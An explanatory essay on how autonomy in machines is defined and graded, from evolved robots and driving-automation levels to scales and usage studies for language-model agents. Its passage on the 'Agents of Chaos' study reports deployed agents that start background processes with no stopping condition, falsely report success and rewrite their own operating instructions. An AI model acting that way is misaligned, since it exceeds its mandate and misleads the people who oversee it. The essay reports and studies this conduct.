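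It isn't obvious whether a frozen system, one that no longer learns, counts as autonomous under Russell and Norvig's wording. Ziemke and Sharkey describe an experiment by Husbands and colleagues in which a mobile robot with a camera had to approach a white paper triangle on a wall and avoid rectangles. The researchers bred the robot's controller instead of writing it, copying the more successful controllers with small random changes over many generations. This process also determined which parts of the camera image the controller used, and many of the resulting robots relied on only two pixels. Husbands and colleagues found the results hard to analyse and often quite unlike anything they would have designed. But individual robots bred this way typically learn nothing during their own "lifetime".

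The triangle-seeking robot doesn't rely on its designers' knowledge, since they didn't know that two pixels were enough to recognize a triangle. It doesn't rely on its own experience either, because the lessons came from earlier robots. The dung beetle is in much the same position, and Russell and Norvig treat evolution as its designer. To be consistent, they should treat the breeding process as the robot's designer and deny that the robot is autonomous. If someone replaced the triangle with a shape that looked the same at those two pixels, the robot would presumably keep approaching it indefinitely.

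A system can also adjust to events without learning anything permanent. In another experiment, Ziemke had a small wheeled robot approach objects inside a circle and avoid identical objects outside it. The robot could sense the line as it crossed but not which side it was on, so it changed how it responded to objects after each crossing. In its type of network, some weights change from moment to moment, but other parts of the network control how they change. One could say either that the robot learns where it is or that it only switches between two settings it already had.

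Language-model coding agents raise the same question. Their weights usually stay fixed while they work, but an agent can read an error message and try something else, and the message remains in the text it is working from. A sphex wasp built this way would soon recognize the experimenter's trick, but it would fall for it again in a new session unless it had kept notes. The agent has some autonomy if relying on "its own percepts" is enough, but none if autonomy requires a lasting change in the program.

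At the other extreme, some very simple machines do learn in use. Walter gave one of his tortoises a learning box in 1951. The tortoise already moved towards light, and when Walter repeatedly blew a whistle as the light came on, it began to move towards the whistle too. If he then kept blowing the whistle without the light, the tortoise stopped responding to the whistle.

A heating controller can learn even more simply. Suppose it has to warm a room by seven o'clock and starts with an estimate, *L*, of how many minutes this takes. Each morning it measures the actual time, *T*, and moves its estimate halfway towards it:

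*L*(new) = *L* + ½(*T* − *L*)

If the first estimate is 60 minutes and the room really takes 40, the next estimates are 50, 45 and 42.5. The controller has learned something about the room that its designer did not know, and anyone can work out by hand what it will do next.

*Research and Education Towards Smart and Sustainable World* (2020) would call this controller automatic. It classes adaptive systems as automatic, along with learning systems that use external control signals, and reserves "autonomous" for learning systems that need no external control during operation apart from an initial goal. Learning is therefore necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. The tortoise would be hard to classify, since the whistle could be either an external control signal or just a noise in its environment.

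### How the criteria come apart

If the four criteria measured the same thing, machines that met one would tend to meet the others. They don't, as a few of the machines above show:

| Machine | Made its own rules? | Copes with open surroundings? | Actions hard to foretell from the program? | Learns in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot bred to find triangles | Arguably | Little sign of it | Yes | No |
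| Heating controller that learns warm-up times | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cleaner that turns at random in corners | No | To some extent | Yes | No |
| Self-driving car that follows written rules | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Chess program that searches for moves | No | No | Yes | No |

The first two rows matter most because they show that a machine's predictability doesn't depend on whether it is still learning, although people often assume that learning makes machines unpredictable. The triangle-seeking robot is hard to predict even though it has stopped learning, while the heating controller keeps learning and is easy to predict. A rule meant to exclude unpredictable systems by targeting those that learn would cover the heating controller and miss the robot, unless it also covered learning before use.

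The row for the self-driving car helps explain why people disagree about what to call it, even if they agree on how it works. Scharre and Horowitz call it automated because they have in mind a complex system that follows rules. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* uses the "autonomous car" as a standard example because a car has to deal with other drivers and pedestrians.

### A matter of degree

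Many writers respond that no such line exists. Scharre and Horowitz see no clear boundaries between automatic, automated and autonomous, and Alwardt and Krüger are certain that nobody will draw a sharp one. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal*, quote with approval Boden's view that autonomy "is not an all-or-nothing property" and has several dimensions. On Boden's account, an individual is more autonomous the more its behaviour comes from inner mechanisms that it generated itself, that respond well to the particular situation, and that it can modify in light of wider concerns. This account combines the source of the rules, the handling of the environment and something like learning, and a system can have more or less of each.

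The degree view fits the evidence, since every criterion has borderline cases, but few of its supporters say how to measure the degrees. Froese and colleagues admit that researchers often leave requirements such as "stability" and "flexibility" undefined. One of their suggestions, from dynamical systems theory, is to measure stability by how long a system takes to return to its earlier state after a disturbance. This can be measured, but a good thermostat might score very well on it.

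*Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (2008) proposes an actual formula, which it presents as tentative. Let *S*(*t*) be the state of the system at time *t*. The measure is the conditional mutual information

*I*( *S*(*t*+1) ; *S*(*t*) | history of the environment ),

or how much the system's present state reveals about its next state to someone who already knows everything the environment has done. A street lamp that switches on whenever it is dark scores zero, because the daylight alone determines what the lamp does. A machine that picks each state at random also scores zero, because its present state reveals nothing about the next. The formula therefore avoids the mistake of rewarding randomness.

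The formula assumes that the system cannot influence its environment. If the system fully controls its environment, the proposal is to leave out the environment's history, which is largely the system's own doing, and use the mutual information between the system's successive states. Most robots fall between these two cases. The formula also gives high scores to some very simple machines. A clock hand that starts at a random hour and steps round 12 positions scores log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, because its present position completely determines the next one and the environment has no influence. The clock is independent of its surroundings but has no autonomy by Russell and Norvig's standard.

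Not everyone accepts that autonomy comes in degrees. Froese and colleagues distinguish the autonomy of behaviour, which they regard as a matter of degree, from the autonomy of systems that produce and maintain themselves, as living cells do. The biologist Francisco Varela held that a system either produces itself in this way or doesn't. This sharp line would put living things on one side and all current robots on the other, so it couldn't be used to distinguish current robots from one another.

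The practical objection to the degree view is that some decisions are yes-or-no. *Automated control and autonomy* stresses that both engineering and law need clear definitions. A safety engineer has to decide whether a machine must undergo the tests for autonomous systems, and a court has to decide whether a statute applies. A definition can draw a clear line without a natural boundary, just as countries set a voting age even though people mature gradually and at different rates.

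A voting age is a workable threshold because birth dates are easy to check, and the four criteria differ a lot in how easy they are to check. Learning in use is probably the easiest to turn into a threshold, since an engineer with access to the software can find out whether the program or its weights can change after delivery. A regulator can also list the conditions in which a machine may operate and test it under them, although no list covers everything that might happen in an open environment. Predictability would require agreement on whose predictions count and what error rate to allow. The source of the rules is the least promising criterion, because two experts could examine the same training records and disagree about whether the machine or its trainers made the rules.

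Even the easier checks depend on access to a system's software because, as Alwardt and Krüger point out, the differences lie mostly in source code and software settings, and much less in hardware. An arms inspector could not tell by looking which of two outwardly identical drones was still learning, and a software update could turn learning on or off after the inspection.

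## Scales of independence from a human operator

Many engineers avoid the dispute over "automatic" and "autonomous" by defining autonomy as how much of a job the operator hands over to the machine. They rank machines from those that a person controls throughout to those that nobody has to watch. A machine's rank doesn't depend on how it works inside, so a clockwork timer and a neural network rank the same if they leave the operator the same work.

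### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed the best-known of these scales while reviewing how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Nobody could yet build a robot that did one-off jobs on the seabed alone, so the practical question was how to divide the work between an operator and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the ten levels roughly as follows:

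| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
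| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

At levels 1 to 4, the computer can only help, because nothing happens until the person acts. At level 5, it acts only if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects, so it goes ahead even if the person is distracted. From level 7 upwards, the computer's freedom to act hardly changes, and the levels differ mostly in what the person finds out afterwards.

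The scale also ignores how difficult the job is. A landmine consults nobody and reports to nobody, so it belongs at level 10.

### Four stages, four scores

The ten levels mostly describe how a person and a computer share a decision, but an operator also has to gather information beforehand and act afterwards. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

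Consider an imaginary console on a warship, from which an operator controls missiles that shoot down incoming threats:

| Stage | What the console does | What the operator can still do | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sweeps the sky with radar and records every moving object | Point the radar at a particular sector | High |
| Analysing it | Estimates each object's course and speed, labels it as a missile or an aircraft, and ranks the threats | Correct a label | High |
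| Deciding | Recommends a target and waits for approval | Approve or refuse | Level 5 of 10 |
| Acting | Aims, launches and guides the missile | Destroy the missile in flight | High |

If the operator switches the console to automatic mode, it announces a target and fires after a set delay unless the operator objects. This moves the deciding stage from level 5 to level 6 and leaves the other three stages unchanged. A single score for the whole console could easily hide this change, the one a captain would most want to know about.

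The separate scores can still mislead, because each stage depends on the one before. The operator approves a launch based on the software's label. If the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile and the operator has no other way to check, the approval adds very little, and the score for deciding overstates the operator's control.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers choose which functions to automate, and how far. They accepted heavy automation of the first two stages if the equipment was reliable, but advised keeping a person in charge of decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences. For the console, this favours approval mode, provided the operator can independently check the labels.

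### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually reduce these scales to the three arrangements in SIPRI's report, with a human in, on or out of the loop. Alwardt and Krüger quote a 2012 version in which the campaign group Human Rights Watch applied them to selecting targets and using force. The operator of the warship's console is in the loop in approval mode, where the console waits for permission, and on the loop in automatic mode, where the operator can only object.

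Whether a human "on the loop" really supervises anything depends on how much time there is. Let *d* be the distance of the incoming missile when the console announces that it will fire, *f* the distance at which it has to fire, and *v* the missile's speed. The time available for a veto is then

*t* = (*d* − *f*) / *v*

Suppose the announcement comes when the missile is 4,500 metres away, the console must fire when it is 1,500 metres away, and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. The operator has 10 seconds. If the missile flies twice as fast, the operator has 5 seconds. If four of these faster missiles arrive together, the operator has little more than a second for each.

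People can press a button within a fraction of a second of seeing a light they were expecting, but the operator also has to notice which object the console has selected, consider whether it might be a friendly aircraft, and look for evidence. If this takes 8 seconds, the operator can supervise the console's response to the slower missile but not to the faster one, even though the equipment, the training and the label "on the loop" are the same for both.

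At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's original scale, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The 2000 version gives the person only a "restricted time to veto", as does a five-level scale for weapons by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which Alwardt and Krüger also quote. The change matters because a veto is close to a right of approval only if the operator has plenty of time to use it, and an operator with two seconds is closer to a spectator.

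According to Alwardt and Krüger, many models do not distinguish human supervision from the absence of human control, on the assumption that people can only supervise poorly in practice. Alwardt and Krüger do distinguish them, partly because diplomats at the UN talks have taken supervision seriously. The case for the distinction is strengthened by the control an operator can exercise before a missile appears. A captain might allow automatic mode only when no friendly aircraft are nearby, or only for objects approaching from one direction. These restrictions limit when and where the system may act, but they do not protect an aircraft that later strays into the sector.

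### Adding the mission and the surroundings

The 2008 NIST glossary is part of ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework with separate axes for mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from humans. A landmine's independence therefore does not by itself determine its rank. Evaluators can assess independence by, for example, how often an operator has to interact with the vehicle and the operator's workload.

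Combining the axes into a single score can hide large differences in independence. Suppose an evaluator scores each axis out of 10, and gives a robot vacuum cleaner 1 for its mission, 2 for its environment and 9 for independence. A bomb-disposal robot that a soldier steers by remote control might get 6, 5 and 1. Both average 4, although the vacuum cleaner needs no operator and the bomb-disposal robot cannot move without one. To rank them, the evaluator has to decide how much each axis should count, which depends on what they want a robot for.

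### Six levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers, kept to a single set of levels for road vehicles but defined them in much more detail. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, starts from the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events. The task excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to travel. The levels depend on who does which part of this task and who takes over when something goes wrong.

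| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over after a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver, with limited help | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver, with limited help | Driver | Limited conditions |
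| 3: Conditional | System | System | Person, when alerted | Limited conditions |
| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: Full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

SAE International assigns a level to a feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and at Level 0 on the way home. To count as Level 1 or higher, a feature must do its part of the driving continuously. Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it steps in only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same brake would be at about level 7, since it acts without asking and the driver finds out at once. The ratings differ because SAE's levels are based on the driver's continuing duties, while Sheridan and Verplank's are based on who makes a particular choice.

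At Level 3, a person need not watch the road but must respond if the system issues an alert, whereas a supervisor "on the loop" is supposed to be watching. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring the alarm. The system has to keep driving for at least "several seconds" after the alert. In that time, a person reading a book has to look up, work out what is happening and take the wheel. At 30 metres a second, a normal motorway speed, a car covers 150 metres in five seconds.

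Levels 1 to 4 apply only within an "operational design domain", the set of conditions for which engineers designed the feature. These can include the area, weather, time of day and road type. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

A higher level does not always mean a more capable machine, because some domains are easier than others. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 car that handles mixed traffic in the rain has a much harder task. SAE International acknowledges that, for simplicity, its scale merges two separate dimensions, a system's role and its operating conditions. It therefore requires an accurate description of a feature to give both the level and the domain.

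### A driverless taxi

A driverless taxi that carries passengers around a mapped part of a city in 2026 is at Level 4. Its passengers can sleep, because they have no part in the driving. If a computer fails, or the fog is thicker than its designers allowed for, the taxi has to reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, for example by parking at the roadside with its hazard lights on. However well it drives, it is not at Level 5, because it works only in certain places and conditions.

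A dispatcher still checks that this taxi is ready and puts it into service, and a passenger chooses the destination. SAE International also describes a vehicle that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. In another example, the assistant draws a new path around roadworks. The vehicle remains at Level 4 in both cases because it does all the steering and braking itself. If the assistant took over the steering, J3016 would class that as remote driving, not automation.

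A driverless taxi has a human in the loop when it stops for a bag in front of it and needs a person's approval to move. Moments later, the same taxi may brake for a cyclist without human input. Its SAE level of driving automation doesn't measure how often it needs help, so two companies could both run Level 4 taxis even if one employed ten times as many remote assistants per car.

J3016 advises against calling any of these vehicles autonomous. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018) explains that even a highly self-sufficient vehicle will depend on communication and cooperation with others. This is a weak reason on its own, because a Greek city that bought its grain abroad could still be autonomous. A better reason is that the word suggests a car with its own decision-making process, "almost like a self-governance", as an interviewee named Nicols explains in SAE's own magazine,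 Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022). Nicols adds that engineers have considered the term inappropriate since the first edition of J3016, though it remains in use, including in the magazine's title.

### The case against levels

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science, reviewed many military studies of levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the department abandon such levels. The report argued, as SIPRI later did, that the division of work between people and machines differs between functions and can change during a mission. For example, a surveillance drone may hold its course without help while an analyst on the ground identifies every vehicle on its camera. The drone is then at the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale for steering and near the bottom for identifying vehicles.

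The task force regarded Sheridan's levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at a given time. It blamed other people, not Sheridan, for turning the levels into a development plan in which each level was the next milestone. In its view, such plans directed attention to the computer and away from the operator. The resulting machines did well in expected situations but failed in unexpected ones, and the services had to add staff to compensate.

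Instead of levels of autonomy, the Defense Science Board proposed that designers consider three things about a system: whom it helps, from the pilot up to the mission commander; which phase of the mission it is in; and what it gives up for each improvement. Although the board was impatient with definitions, it used one broad enough to include a thermostat, counting any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous.

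*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) extended the board's criticism. It distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness, because NASA did not fully trust their advanced capabilities and had a large team of engineers manage them closely. A landmine in a field where children play is a fair example of the opposite combination, a machine with more freedom than it can handle. A scale of independence from operators measures only self-directedness, so it ranks the mine above the rover.

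Bradshaw and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a proper order, because it isn't always clear which of two actions is "higher". At levels 7 to 9 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, for example, a machine that acts and then reports to its operator has as much power as one that stays silent, and is probably more useful.

Their broadest objection is that automation changes human work rather than simply removing it. A household robot may do its chores alone, but someone has to set its goals, check its progress and deal with its failures. These tasks need different skills and may come at inconvenient moments. Extra work also tends to use up efficiency gains, a pattern the researchers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems. If a drone needs only half an operator's attention, a commander may well give the operator a second drone.

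The Defense Science Board links friendly-fire deaths to new ways that more autonomous systems can fail, citing a study of the Patriot air-defence missile after the second Gulf War. An operator who no longer tracks aircraft personally may lack the background knowledge to question a wrong label, although the official procedure still depends on the operator to do so.

Some of these points are not arguments against scales. Bradshaw and colleagues say that "autonomous system" is strictly a misnomer, because nothing can perform competently in every task and situation. But few definitions require that, and a person who calls a vacuum cleaner autonomous means only that it can clean a floor. The inventors of the scales also already knew that automation changes human work, and Parasuraman and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing levels carefully.

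A more serious weakness is the evidence for the scales' predictions about human performance. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with much of Kaber's criticism of this evidence. They accept that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that research should move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of real workplaces. If the models don't describe operators' behavior, a designer cannot use a chosen level to predict how well the operator will cope.

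### Why regulators and buyers keep them

A traffic law has to specify who must watch the road, because drivers cannot follow a rule that varies with the function and the moment. Under SAE International's J3016, the driver must watch at Level 2 and the system at Level 3. Buyers also need a definite answer about whether it is safe to fall asleep on the motorway, and that answer changes between Levels 3 and 4. SAE lists these uses among its reasons for having levels, along with settling which vehicles a law covers. Ordered categories also appeal to people in other fields. The US weapons directive sorts weapons by what an operator still has to do, and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the driving levels to AI agents.

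Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how people use J3016. Car buyers consult its levels when choosing a vehicle, and manufacturers and policymakers use them to communicate with one another and with the public. But the researchers found that the levels are less clear to people than they are supposed to be, and that J3016 does not cover all the topics its users need. They want SAE International to revise the levels, but they concede that it is hard to propose a clearly better scheme.

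J3016 avoids some of the faults that the Defense Science Board found in levels of autonomy. It classifies one feature at a time and requires a domain alongside the level. A regulator can also use it to classify finished cars without treating Level 5 as the next milestone for engineers.

A car's SAE level of driving automation is hard to verify. The manufacturer assigns it based on how the system is meant to work and what the user is supposed to do, and SAE International notes that nobody can establish it by observation alone. An inspector could test how well the car drives but would still have to ask the company for its level. A driver who falls asleep at Level 2 still counts as the driver, so a company could sell a car that seems to drive itself, call it Level 2, and leave an inattentive customer responsible for watching the road.

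## How autonomy is graded in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, some form of memory and a task. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, such as running a command or opening a web page, the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that it has finished or a question for the user, or until it reaches a limit. A developer can set the software to require a person's approval for every command, for a few risky ones or for none, without changing the model. Schemes for grading these agents differ on whether a grade should describe this approval setting, the model's ability or a mixture of both.

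### The user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade an agent's autonomy by what its user has to do. They illustrate all five levels with the same example, in which a user asks an agent how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate the user's computer.

- **Level 1, user as operator:** The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarizes reports on request, and offers to complete lines of code.
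- **Level 2, user as collaborator:** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The agent then reads and summarizes reports while the user comes up with hypotheses and analyses the data. If the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether the article is worth the trouble. The user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- **Level 3, user as consultant:** The agent plans and does nearly everything, but asks the user which topics to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, such as leaving the data analysis until later, but may have no way to take over directly.
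- **Level 4, user as approver:** The agent displays its plan but does not wait for comments. It chooses its own datasets and contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants approval for something consequential.
- **Level 5, user as observer:** The agent produces the whole report alone. The user can read a log of its activity and switch it off, but cannot redirect it.

Agents at Levels 3 and 4 both ask the user questions. Before writing up its findings, a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a Level 4 agent might choose a format and ask the user to approve or reject it. Level 5 is less extreme than the term "fully autonomous" suggests, because a user who can switch the agent off is still "on the loop".

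### Capability and permission

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. Their example supports this, since the agent has the same model and tools at every level. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs calculations all day without supervision.

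The definition concerns how much autonomy an agent's designers intended it to have, but the proposed test partly measures the agent's capability. A tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as Level 5. Otherwise the tester adds approvals, then advice, and then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds. The least help it needs to succeed determines its level. A better model would need less help and could therefore get a higher level, even if its developer had changed nothing about when it consults the user.

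*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving an agent two scores. The framework, developed at the oil company ExxonMobil, rates capability from C1, for a model that returns a result when called, to C5, for a system that could run a whole operation. It rates permission from A1 to A5. An agent at A2 may only advise, and one at A3 may act under supervision. At A4, people set the goal and the limits but do not approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies. Reviewers first assess capability, which determines the highest permission available, and then lower the permission until the risk is acceptable.

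One of ExxonMobil's systems finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, works out what caused them and starts jobs to fill them. Each component rates only C3, but together they can pursue the goal "find and fix data gaps", so Zheng and colleagues rate the system C4. The company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential repairs, because a bad repair job could corrupt data that other systems use. A second system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It rates C3 but may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is in the well.

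The two scores let the company change an agent's permission without reassessing its capability. The ceiling on permission is a sensible precaution for a company, but it doesn't describe machines in general. A thermostat can do no more than a C1 system, so the ceiling would limit it to A1 permission, which means acting when a person calls on it, yet thermostats run unsupervised for years. Feng and colleagues accept that a less capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks.

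### Autonomy as one property among four

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as one of four properties that a regulator should know about, each graded from 0 to 5. The others are goal complexity, generality (the range of tasks an agent can do) and efficacy. Efficacy combines how much an agent can affect its environment with how much that environment matters to people, so an agent with slight influence on the physical world scores 3, as does one with moderate influence that works only through people's decisions.

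They apply the scheme to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to two language models, and to a Waymo driverless car:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo can affect only a game and Claude can operate a computer. A law that based monitoring on autonomy alone would require the same level for both.

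The autonomy scores are less convincing than the profile as a whole. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels of driving automation, but their first three levels partly measure capability, because they depend on whether a system can do one task, a range of tasks or most tasks. AlphaGo gets a 3, the level for systems that need a person's input on critical decisions, because people start and end its games and deal with technical faults. But it chooses every move itself. It seems to belong at level 4, for systems that can do everything alone in certain circumstances, if its job is to play Go, though even 3 may be too high if its job includes running a tournament.

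The scheme also places the ability to generate goals at the top of its scale for goal complexity, not its scale for autonomy. An agent could therefore be fully autonomous while pursuing only goals that people gave it.

### Knowing when to hand back control

Mirsky's version of the driving levels adds a requirement that an agent should know its own limits. The scale has an example for each level:

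- **L0:** a factory arm that repeats fixed movements even if a part is missing.
- **L1:** a grammar checker that suggests corrections.
- **L2:** a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans alone but needs help with new obstacles.
- **L3:** a surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.
- **L4:** a warehouse robot that works alone inside a fence, where supervisors can override it.
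- **L5:** a digital agronomist that decides when to plant, irrigate and harvest, and revises its long-term plans without oversight.

At L3 on Mirsky's scale, the agent decides when to return control to a person. An agent can therefore move up that scale by learning when to ask for help. On the scale based on the user's role, however, an agent that consults its user more has less autonomy. A surgical robot that kept stitching through the bleeding would need less from the surgeon, but it would not qualify as L3.

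In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used this scale to grade agents they had deployed in a live laboratory environment. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with them and tried to make them fail. The study, which Mirsky co-authored, places the agents at L2. They could send email and manage files alone, but they could not reliably tell when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. Some turned a brief request into a background process with no stopping condition and then reported success. An agent that gets stuck and waits for help does not qualify for L3 either, because L3 requires the agent to notice the problem and start the handover itself.

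The same agents could install software and rewrite their own operating instructions, actions that Shapira and colleagues consider appropriate to L4. Giving the agents a single level hides the mismatch between what they were free to do and how well they understood their limits. Under the ExxonMobil framework, a reviewer who finds that an agent's permission exceeds its capability must lower the permission.

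### What "level 3" means

In their September 2026 survey, Lassiter and Bent set out four autonomy scales: those of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Feng and colleagues, Morris and colleagues, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Morris and colleagues base their scale on the role of the AI, which is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues use the same two words in reverse order for the role of the *user*, who is a "collaborator" at level 2 and a "consultant" at level 3.

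The numbered scales differ in other ways too:

| Scale | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | User and agent share the work | Agent leads and consults the user | User can only watch or switch off |
| Morris and colleagues | AI has a substantial role when invoked | People and AI work as equals | AI is fully autonomous |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | System does a range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | System does most tasks, with input on critical decisions | System does all tasks without oversight |
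| Mirsky | Agent does well-defined parts of a job alone | Agent decides when to hand back control | Agent is autonomous in all conditions |
| Zheng and colleagues (permission) | Agent may only advise | Agent may act under supervision | Agent may make decisions within set policies |

Depending on the scale, a "level 2 agent" may act alone on part of a job or not be allowed to act at all. Even the top levels differ, since Feng and colleagues require an emergency off-switch at Level 5.

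Some common agents are hard to place on any one scale. Suppose a coding agent plans its own work but waits for the user's approval before each command. On the OECD's four-step scale, which covers only action, it has "low-action autonomy". Morris and colleagues would presumably place it near the top of their scale, because the AI drives the work and a person gives feedback. On the scale based on the user's role, the constant approvals suggest Level 1, but at Level 1 the user also does the planning.

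### Autonomy in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in one "turn", from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. At the time of the study, users had to approve every action by default. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

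The rise was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that experienced users may have been trusting the agent more and giving it harder tasks. Time is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a model that did the same job twice as fast would look less autonomous.

These durations are also not comparable to the "time horizons" published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to do it, and METR's tests involve no user who might interrupt.

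New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. The data fit this conclusion, but interruption rates are ambiguous. Users might rarely interrupt because the work is going well or because they aren't watching, and experienced users might interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

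Approval rates also don't show how closely users supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic suggests that users can also approve out of habit. A user who approves everything without reading it acts more like an observer than an "approver". Anthropic made auto mode, which replaces most of these requests, the default on several subscription plans. The change gave the agent more freedom without a new model, which supports the view that autonomy is a design decision. It also makes later figures harder to interpret, because a user whose agent runs without approvals may never have chosen that setting.

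Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about 10 actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a command. Prompts from experts led to more than twice as many actions as prompts from novices, so Claude acted more autonomously for users who knew more about the work.

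*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, found more friction between users and coding agents. It collected almost 18,000 sessions with several agents from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that its code had failed. The longest turns, again at the 99.9th percentile, lasted almost an hour. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, whereas Anthropic had found that Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted. Different agents can explain only part of this gap, because about 69% of the *SWE-chat* data also came from Claude Code. The two studies covered different users and periods, and each used AI models to label much of its data.

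Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 67% for complex tasks and 87% for simple ones. These figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. However, a person might have reviewed the results later, outside the data Anthropic could see.

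All three sets of coding data largely leave out agents that run with nobody to interrupt them, such as those scheduled to run overnight, where autonomy is probably highest. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use from its study of decisions, although such use was a substantial share of activity, and its data on turn length and interruptions also come from interactive sessions. *SWE-chat* covers conversations between developers and agents, and its analysis filters out data that automated bots seem to have generated.

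### "Varying levels of autonomy" in law

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but it does not define those levels. The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and it may adapt after deployment.

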